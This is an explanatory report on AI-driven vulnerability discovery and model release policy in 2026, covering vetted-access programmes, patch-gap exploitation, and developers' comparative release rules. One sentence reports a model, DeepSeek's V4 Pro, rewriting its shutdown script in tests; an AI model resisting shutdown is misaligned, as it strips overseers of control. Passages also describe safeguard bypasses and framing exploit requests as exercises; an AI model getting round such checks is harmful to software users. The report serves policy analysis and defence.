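Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that the company warned the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. About 50 organisations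 initially took part.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice with the company's estimate that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme reached only a tiny share of them.

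The model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects that many other products depend on. The table shows the progress of that work as of 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
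| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some of these flaws were reported without the checks because maintainers had asked for the findings directly. Anthropic said the figure was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers, often volunteers, already had too much work. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

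Organisations that repair their own code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser after testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In April as a whole, it fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

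Schneier was much less impressed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He called the programme "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic says that releasing details would endanger people who have not yet updated. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check most of the numbers. Mozilla's figures are stronger evidence because Mozilla did the repairs itself.

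Much less is known about installation, because Anthropic's counts stop once a patch is released. Even some Firefox users are slow to update, and Mozilla ordinarily protects them by keeping detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Nobody has published how many computers had received the Glasswing fixes before other models caught up.

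### Other vetted-access programmes

OpenAI has a similar early-access project called Daybreak. It had earlier piloted Trusted Access, an invitation-only program for security teams whose legitimate work resembles an attack, according to OpenAI documentation quoted by hackernoobtips. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved professionals use its models without certain safeguards.

These schemes can continue after a model's general release. According to mythos.one, Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with a system that passes high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Vetted defenders therefore kept an advantage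 over ordinary customers after the first 63 days, but the size of that advantage depended on how well the new safeguards worked.

Governments can help with the later stages. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that receives reports of flaws found with AI, verifies them and passes the most urgent to the people who can act on them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

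### The odds that defenders finish first

Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a window works, meaning that defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public gets the model. The formula assumes that attackers find a substitute at a constant rate λ, as in the rest of Commey's model, that defenders finish at a constant rate μ, and that the public gets the model after a time τ.

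At any moment t, the chance that defenders are just finishing is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the developer never released the model. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the release date.

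If μ = 2.5 and λ = 2 per year, defenders need 4.8 months on average and attackers need six. For a six-month window, the first part is 2.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.556, and the second is 1 − e^(−2.25), or 0.895, so defenders finish first about 50% of the time. For a two-week window, the second part falls to 0.159, and the chance that defenders finish first falls to about 9%.

These inputs are illustrative. Commey chose 2.5 as an example, and a λ of 2 represents an average wait of six months. The table keeps λ at 2 and varies how quickly defenders work.

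| Length of window | Defenders need 1 month on average | 4.8 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 30% | 7% | 3% |
| 2 weeks | 36% | 9% | 4% |
| 4 months | 85% | 43% | 21% |
| 6 months | 86% | 50% | 26% |
| 7 months | 86% | 52% | 28% |
| No release date | 86% | 56% | 33% |

Beyond a few months, extra time adds little because attackers have often found a substitute by then. Speeding up repairs helps more. With a six-month window, cutting the average repair time from 4.8 months to one month raises the chance of success from 50% to 86%. Extending the window instead could not raise it above 56%. Commey gives a more extreme example in which defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then works 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would work hardly more often.

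The formula treats defence as a single job that is either finished or not. It doesn't account for fixes failing, organisations installing them at different speeds, or selected partners leaking the model. In practice, defence consists of thousands of separate jobs, so a two-week window could provide some protection even if most of them remained unfinished. Commey would tie the release date to results, such as tested patches and help for organisations that cannot deploy them alone, rather than to a set number of days.

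### GLM-5.3 and its two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, while it tested the model and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks in simulated environments. The company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than it expected.

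Z.ai published these scores with the model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies the Anthropic model in the comparison as Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
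| ExploitGym (attacks built in six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind them at turning flaws into attacks, where it was closer to the older Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. Irregular's independent test also found a large advance among open-weight models. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for a downloadable model.

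#### Who had access

Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 before its weights came out. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprinted WIRED article, describes a limited release to trusted partners, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a public API. These accounts are probably compatible, because eWeek describes a tiered rollout in which only vetted security partners could use the sensitive features for building attacks. Ordinary customers could apparently use the hosted model with those features restricted.

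Z.ai tested the model with organisations including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The named testers were all Chinese. Z.ai also opened a scanning service, OpenVuln, and offered to check open-source projects for their maintainers.

#### What the two weeks achieved

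Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. If the findings prove correct, that is a substantial contribution to defence. But because the ledger appeared on 14 August, the two-week delay cannot have led to the discoveries and could only have given people time to repair the flaws.

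Two weeks was very little time to patch flaws and get the fixes to users. If the flaws GLM-5.3 found took as long to patch as those Mythos Preview found, the patch for a flaw reported on 14 August would have come out on about 28 August, the day the weights were released, and users would have had no time to install it before the release. Nobody has published a count of the fixes that reached users in those two weeks.

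The delay had little lasting effect on the model's safeguards either. After the release, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is plausible because Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once its weights were public.

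Z.ai also seems to have released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back the full model. The blogger jyn argues that anyone with some savings can run Flash day and night and use it for attacks with almost no human involvement. That may exaggerate Flash's reliability, but delaying only the largest version of a model gives defenders no extra time against attacks that a smaller, released version can carry out.

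#### Brockman's warning

On 17 August, while GLM-5.3's weights were still private, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to its announcement and warned that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". According to the copy of the WIRED article on traeai, he called the intrusion at Hugging Face "a watershed moment for cybersecurity" because it gave a glimpse of what typical attackers would soon be able to do.

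Brockman had a commercial interest in the argument, and his example involved a closed model from his own company, but the forecast was still reasonable. In the formula, releasing GLM-5.3 would sharply raise λ for many attackers on the same day.

Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than five weeks after the release, Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. Lambert took this as evidence against banning open-weight models. But it is weak evidence that the threat is small, because Z.ai receives no records from private copies and a victim may never learn which model an attacker used. Criminals may also need more than five weeks to build a new tool into their operations.

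#### Was the delay marketing?

A safety delay is good publicity because it signals to customers that a model is unusually powerful, as the headlines about GPT-2 did in 2019. Schneier had already criticized Glasswing on these grounds. Z.ai had reasons to want the attention. According to eWeek, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea said the company was on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing". Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the safety tests were finished, published its best scores immediately and kept selling hosted access.

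While the US government was considering rules for open-weight models, Z.ai admitted that its own model could be dangerous. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. The company may have wanted both safety and publicity, but the delay was too short for most repairs.

### Kimi K3's eleven days

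Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The eleven-day gap was close to GLM-5.3's two weeks, but Moonshot opened its service to the public from the start. Attackers could sign up as early as defenders, so the gap gave defenders no exclusive access.

In the interval before the weights came out, the British and American institutes tested the model's hacking ability, and Moonshot could still monitor customers and close accounts. If the tests had revealed an unexpected danger, Moonshot could have cancelled the release. An interval like this is long enough to reconsider a release, but probably too short to repair much software.

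### When a fix reveals the flaw

Users can remain at risk even when a flaw is found and fixed early. Developers of open-source software usually publish a fix in the source code before they ship it to users in a new version. Anyone who reads the code during this interval, known as the patch gap, can learn about a flaw that most users still have. Working out how to exploit it used to take expertise that few people had.

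Researchers at Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could now do that work on six versions of Firefox, which between them were current from 17 September to 26 October (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). For each version, the model received the browser, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the day that version was released. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then let it work without further help for up to 48 hours. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise which ones mattered.

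Success meant producing a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic offline test environment, so a newcomer might not be able to repeat an attack for $1,000.

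None of the providers' safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. This weakens the case for relying on hosted access to catch such misuse, at least with these providers.

Attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also depended on a separate flaw that nobody had reported. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues do not regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from a better model or better instructions.

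Firefox had also benefited more visibly from early access to Mythos Preview than any other product. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in the spring, but a downloadable model could still break into its browser in the autumn. The repairs may have made attacks harder, but they did not remove every flaw that a model like GLM-5.3 could exploit.

Keeping source code private offers only partial protection. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built eight complete attacks. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

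#### Shortening the patch gap

Defenders therefore face a second delay, between when a fix is published and when they install it. A large early-access programme can make this delay more dangerous, because it produces thousands of fixes and each may reveal the flaw it repairs. An organisation that installs fixes slowly could temporarily be worse off than if nobody had found the flaws.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a developer publishes a fix the day after one weekly release and ships it in the next, users wait six days for it. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to build an attack, so users would be exposed for at least four days, and longer if they do not update at once. Attackers may also start quickly. KIberblick describes a case from August in which somebody scanned a security fix for the programming language OCaml ten minutes after its maintainer posted it.

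Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to users faster, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they repair. These changes would help defenders whichever models attackers use. The changes are harder for volunteer projects to make, because these projects often rely on public review to check that a fix works.

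### What four to seven months allows

AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, or roughly 120 to 210 days. Mythos Preview's partners had close to the lower end of that range, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, Epoch AI's broader hacking index put GLM-5.3 level with somewhat older closed models. Anthropic had expected more time. On 2 June, it predicted that many other companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, but the first downloadable model with comparable skill at building attacks arrived less than three months later.

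Four months is a useful amount of time for a company that writes its own software and updates it automatically. The company could spend a month searching for flaws, two weeks on each serious repair and a week or two shipping the fixes, with several teams working in parallel. Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Browser makers, cloud providers and large software companies are the clearest examples of such companies, and many of them were among the first Glasswing partners.

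Open-source projects have less time to spare. By convention, researchers give a maintainer 90 days before they publish a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner. If somebody found a flaw on the first day and the maintainer finished a patch on day 89, users would have until about day 134 to install it. That is within a seven-month lag but after the end of a four-month one. Products that include the project's code then need their own updates.

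Four to seven months is often too short for makers and owners of devices that update slowly. According to KIberblick, Epoch AI's researchers were particularly worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months to reach users. A router maker may have to wait for a repaired component, test it on each model and then persuade customers to install the update.

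The window is also too short for hospitals, utilities and public bodies that run equipment whose manufacturers no longer support it. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI lists ageing and end-of-life systems and inconsistent patching among the long-standing weaknesses that attackers already exploit. Without a patch, a longer window helps only if the organisation uses it to replace the equipment or isolate it from the network. Small organisations outside the vetted programmes may not hear about a flaw until its fix becomes public.

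Each new closed model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, as Mozilla discovered when it moved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and open-weight models may find the same flaws a few months later. If that lag stays at four to seven months, an organisation that needs a year to install fixes will always be running software with flaws that an open-weight model can find.

Such organisations need protection that does not depend on any one patch arriving in time. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication and detailed logs that help detect intrusions. These measures can limit what an attacker gains from a flaw, though they will not remove it. Organisations can start on them without access to a restricted model.

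## How developers' release rules take rival models into account

Several developers have written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, and some of these rules depend on what rivals have already released.

A fixed capability threshold is an ability that a model must not have unless strong safeguards are in place, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. The developer tests for that ability, and the result doesn't depend on other companies' models. Under a comparative rule, the developer compares a new model with existing ones. It might, for example, publish any model that is no better at hacking than one people can already download.

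The large American developers have mostly used fixed thresholds, with clauses for comparing a model with its rivals in exceptional cases. DeepSeek first compares a model with its rivals and applies fixed limits only to its stronger models.

### Exceptions for a careless rival

Companies revise these rules often, so the date of each version matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous abilities, including biology and hacking. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. But if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. The reasoning is that the rival has already raised the risk, so OpenAI's safeguards can prevent less harm than before. OpenAI must meet four conditions:

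- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival's release happened.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it works best when the rival is also a closed developer. Suppose the rival's filters stop 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%. OpenAI could weaken its filters, but they would still have to stop more than 60%. If the rival publishes its weights instead, people can run private copies without filters, and almost any filter on OpenAI's service would be more protective than that.

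The judgement about overall risk then becomes the main limit. It could still stop OpenAI from weakening its safeguards, because some people who would misuse an easy-to-use hosted service would not set up their own copy of a rival's model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than the rival. In February 2026, it replaced this policy with one that builds rivals' behaviour into its basic structure by separating the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the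 whole industry.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is vaguer. It says that some protections do much less for society if only one company adopts them, and that whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on what other companies do. This argument is fairly strong for protecting weights against theft, since a thief can target whichever laboratory has the weakest security. It is weaker for filters, which can stop a casual user even if another service has none.

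Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 builds a comparison with other models into its top risk category, which covers models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. Meta stops developing such a model if it cannot reduce the risk. If a rival publishes a model that enables the same scenario, Meta's model is arguably no longer unique, and Meta could move it out of the top category without invoking an exception. The model might still fall into the next category, for models that give significant help towards such a scenario, and Meta would not release those either.

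### Safe reference models in the EU code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025), a voluntary code for developers, also allows comparisons, letting a developer do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must already have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences likely to raise the risk. A developer that meets these conditions does not need outside evaluators to test the model.

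This rule requires more than the existence of an equally capable model. A rival's model can serve as the reference only if someone has properly assessed it, however many people have downloaded it. A developer is more likely to know enough about its own earlier models than about a competitor's, so the rule probably helps most with updates.

For security, the code uses a simpler comparison and exempts a model from its rules on protecting weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense only if the two models are strong in similar areas, since a model that is weaker overall could still be better at one dangerous task.

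### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared the model's risks with both a fixed threshold and rival models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. Because anyone could change the model after release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

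They first trained the model to stop refusing requests. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, its closed reasoning model, and found the altered model weaker in both areas. OpenAI had already judged that o3 did not reach the High threshold in either area, so it concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not either.

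The comparison with open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, was closer. The altered gpt-oss may have been slightly better at biology than any model people could already download. But on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close without any special training. Similar training might have brought the other models even closer, so gpt-oss probably added less than the comparison suggested.

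OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing the weights. The result against the High threshold mattered more under its own framework. If the altered model had reached High, its similarity to DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models would have justified release only if OpenAI had also met the conditions of its exception for careless rivals.

The tests also had limits. OpenAI has better training tools than most attackers, but attackers can keep working on a published model for years and use methods that did not exist in August 2025. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. As a precaution, OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology in July 2025, so its best systems were already near the threshold.

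### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on the evening of 3 December 2026. The document had disappeared from its website by the next day, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), although users had saved copies. Guancha gave no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether the policy still applies in this form.

In the document, DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights. It argued that open weights speed up research, let outsiders examine a model and let users keep their data on their own machines. It also argued that defenders can adapt a downloaded model and depend less on any one provider. The policy is meant to manage the risks of publication while keeping these benefits.

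#### Four risks and two kinds of approval

The policy covers four risk areas:

- Cyberattacks, especially large-scale ones.
- Chemical and biological risks, including help with designing, obtaining or using a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people or influencing those who make major decisions.
- Loss of control, which Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, describes as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model. Warning signs include deception, self-copying and attempts to gain power.

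In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is different from one that shows that tendency, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

A model that DeepSeek clears for its own service still needs separate approval before its weights are released, according to the trade article *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before publishing weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas without the filters that run on its servers. This precaution is sensible because Concordia AI had recently found that V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script far more often without guardrails.

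#### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each candidate model with the strongest downloadable models and the leading models available only through controlled services. The table is based on Cheng (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, with details on approval from Liu.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety evaluation |
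| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply safeguards, consider a staged release and get approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Document a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and get the committee's approval |

For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release, which favours measures such as filtering the training data over filters on its servers.

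A red line is a level of risk that the developer should not exceed. DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, written by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha reports five red lines across the four areas. The analysis considers where the model will run, who might cause harm, and what the model would enable them to do. A safety margin is the gap between the red line and the risk that remains after safeguards.

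If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. The alternatives, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), are to pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

#### How existing models would be graded

DeepSeek gives a model a separate tier in each risk area, regardless of its overall ranking (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). The policy applies only to DeepSeek, but other companies' models illustrate how these tiers would work.

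Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, between GLM-5.2's 24% and the leading American models' average of 76%, so it would have been L2 in hacking before its weights came out. Concordia AI found V4 Pro weaker than the best open-weight models in hacking and biology, so it would probably have been L1 in both.

GLM-5.3 is harder to grade. By Z.ai's figures, it slightly outscored Claude Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, 84.5% to 83.8%, but was well behind at building attacks, 54.4% to 78.0%. It would be L3 if DeepSeek counted the highest tier on any hacking test, but L2 if DeepSeek averaged the two tests, which would give GLM-5.3 about 69 and Mythos 5 about 81. The choice of method would determine whether the developer needed a documented safety margin.

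#### What the policy leaves to judgement

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. DeepSeek therefore has to decide how to combine different tests and how large the safety margin must be. Cheng considers measuring that margin one of the real tests of the policy.

The choice of closed models for comparison can also change the tier. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model, scored 41%. A candidate scoring 50% would be L3 if DeepSeek compared it only with public models and L2 if the comparison included Mythos Preview.

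Outsiders would see only part of DeepSeek's reasoning about a release. The company promises to publish a model card with each general-purpose model, and the card will include a summary of the test results and the reasons for release. DeepSeek records the safety margin internally and has not promised to publish the full analysis for its most capable models.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from teams such as safety, law, policy and product. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek also separates the teams that test models from those that manage releases. That should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test, but a company that benefits from releasing models still makes the final decision. Liu doubts that companies will always follow such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

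### A rival's release can lower the tier

Suppose DeepSeek's hacking tests give a candidate a score of 110. The best open-weight model scores 100 and the best closed model 150, so the candidate is L2. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval. Then a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 112. The candidate now scores below the best open-weight model, so it becomes L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after the ordinary evaluation.

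The candidate has not changed and can do the same harm as before. Its tier can also fall when closed models improve.

| Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier of a candidate scoring 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 108 | L3 |
| 100 | 150 | L2 |
| 112 | 150 | L1 |

The pace of closed developers therefore affects how strict DeepSeek's rules are. Guancha reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. If that delays the finished model, the boundary between L2 and L3 may stay lower for longer, and a DeepSeek model finished in the meantime would be more likely to need a documented safety margin.

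Such a change in tier could happen quickly. On 27 July 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a candidate scoring 40% on ExploitBench would have been L2. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had scored 54.4%, 32 days later on 28 August, and the same candidate would have become L1 without DeepSeek having to make it any safer.

#### The case for moving the tier

Low marginal risk is a good reason for the change in tier. Once people can download a model that scores 112, publishing one that scores 110 gives most attackers little that they could not already get.

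But two models with equal scores can pose different risks. If the rival's model needs 64 chips and DeepSeek's runs on a laptop, DeepSeek's model could give the ability to far more people, including opportunistic attackers. A model with weaker refusals could also do more harm than a slightly more capable one. The ordinary evaluation could catch some of these differences, but DeepSeek requires less scrutiny for L1 models because of their test scores.

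#### Small steps that add up

If the tests are accurate, L1 releases cannot raise the highest capability available in downloadable models. That maximum rises only when a developer publishes an L2 or L3 model, or when a company with no such policy publishes a stronger model.

Suppose several developers are each willing to release a model that scores up to 10% higher than the previous best. The best open-weight model starts at 100, and the red line is at 150, although no one could locate it exactly in practice.

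| Release | Score | Increase over previous best | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

Every release passes the comparison with the previous best, but the fifth crosses the red line. The risk may also rise faster than the score. If a model becomes able to complete an attack without human help at a score between 146 and 161, the fifth release could add more risk than the other four combined.

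Comparative rules also affect the order in which developers release their models. A company with an L2 candidate has a reason to wait for a rival to publish a stronger model, because it will then face fewer checks. If every company waited, releases would slow down, but one developer without a comparative rule could publish a stronger model and lower the tier for all the others.

### Limits that do not move

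The usual reply to this objection is to keep a fixed red line. In the example, a limit of 150 would allow the first four releases and stop the fifth, regardless of earlier releases. DeepSeek's policy includes red lines, but it requires the red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. If a rival had already published the model scoring 161, a DeepSeek candidate scoring 155 would be L1, so it would not need the analysis even though it exceeded the limit.

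DeepSeek could still stop the release under its general rule against unacceptable risk. Requiring the red-line analysis for every model above a fixed capability level, regardless of its tier, would be more reliable. DeepSeek would have to run more tests, but it could still skip the analysis for models clearly too weak to cause serious harm.

A fixed red line also has practical problems. Researchers can measure a model's test performance much more easily than the risk of a biological attack, and nobody knows which score corresponds to an unacceptable danger. If a rival has already released a model that crosses the line, withholding a second one prevents less harm than withholding the first would have, though it may still delay opportunistic attackers.

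#### Comparing models with an earlier date

Another reply is to measure the total increase in risk from a fixed date, so that releasing a stronger rival would not change the starting point. If developers in the example allowed a total increase of 30% from the starting score of 100, the first two releases would pass, and the third, at 133, would not.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses a fixed baseline. The 2025 framework compares the help a model would give a novice with the help available from the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT and the chatbots that followed it. Later models, even those used by millions of people, therefore do not make it easier for a new model to stay below the threshold.

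An old baseline eventually becomes less useful for predicting what a release will change. A novice in 2026 can already get help from many models, so a comparison with 2021 might show a large effect even if the new model adds almost nothing. Defences may also have improved since then. A limit on the total increase can also seem unfair, because a company planning the third release would have to stop because of two that others made.

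Cheng reports that for each harm it identifies, DeepSeek plans to record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. Recording both contributions would be useful if DeepSeek used them for different decisions. It could use the cumulative figure to decide how thoroughly to test a model and how urgently to warn defenders, and the marginal figure to help estimate what withholding the model could prevent. But Cheng mentions no limit on the cumulative contribution.

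### Choosing a degree of openness

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, proposes a tiered approach to release. Developers would decide how open to make a model based on its assessed risks and demonstrated safety rather than on ideology or commercial pressure. They would have to provide evidence before widening access, and could not point to a rival's model instead, as a purely comparative rule would allow.

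Under such an approach, the developer of the candidate scoring 110 could offer hosted access to everyone and let vetted security teams download the weights while evaluation continues. If the tests showed little danger, the developer could then publish the weights. A rival's release would be one piece of evidence about what the model would add, but would not automatically move the model to a more open tier. Weights shared only with vetted teams could still leak, as LLaMA's did.

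Developers can also change the model instead of the access level. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to limit the risks of publishing the weights, according to Guancha. If this works, they could publish a model that is strong at ordinary work but weaker at attacks. The model would also be less useful to security teams. Attackers could try to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning, so Alibaba and Tencent would need to test their weakened models as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, by trying to make them dangerous again.

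## Government policy on downloadable frontier models

Companies write these release rules for themselves and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A government can make rules binding, but only on people, companies and equipment within its reach, so it cannot control weights that somebody has already downloaded in another country.

### What a government can reach

| Target | What a government can do | What it cannot prevent this way |
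|---|---|---|
| Chips | Limit who may buy or rent them | Use of models that already exist |
| Developers on its territory | Require tests or a licence, or forbid publication | Publication by foreign developers |
| Hosts and download sites | Forbid them to offer a model, or make them liable for harm | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Public purchasers | Refuse products that contain a model | Most private use |
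| Users | Punish people for using a model | Use that nobody detects |

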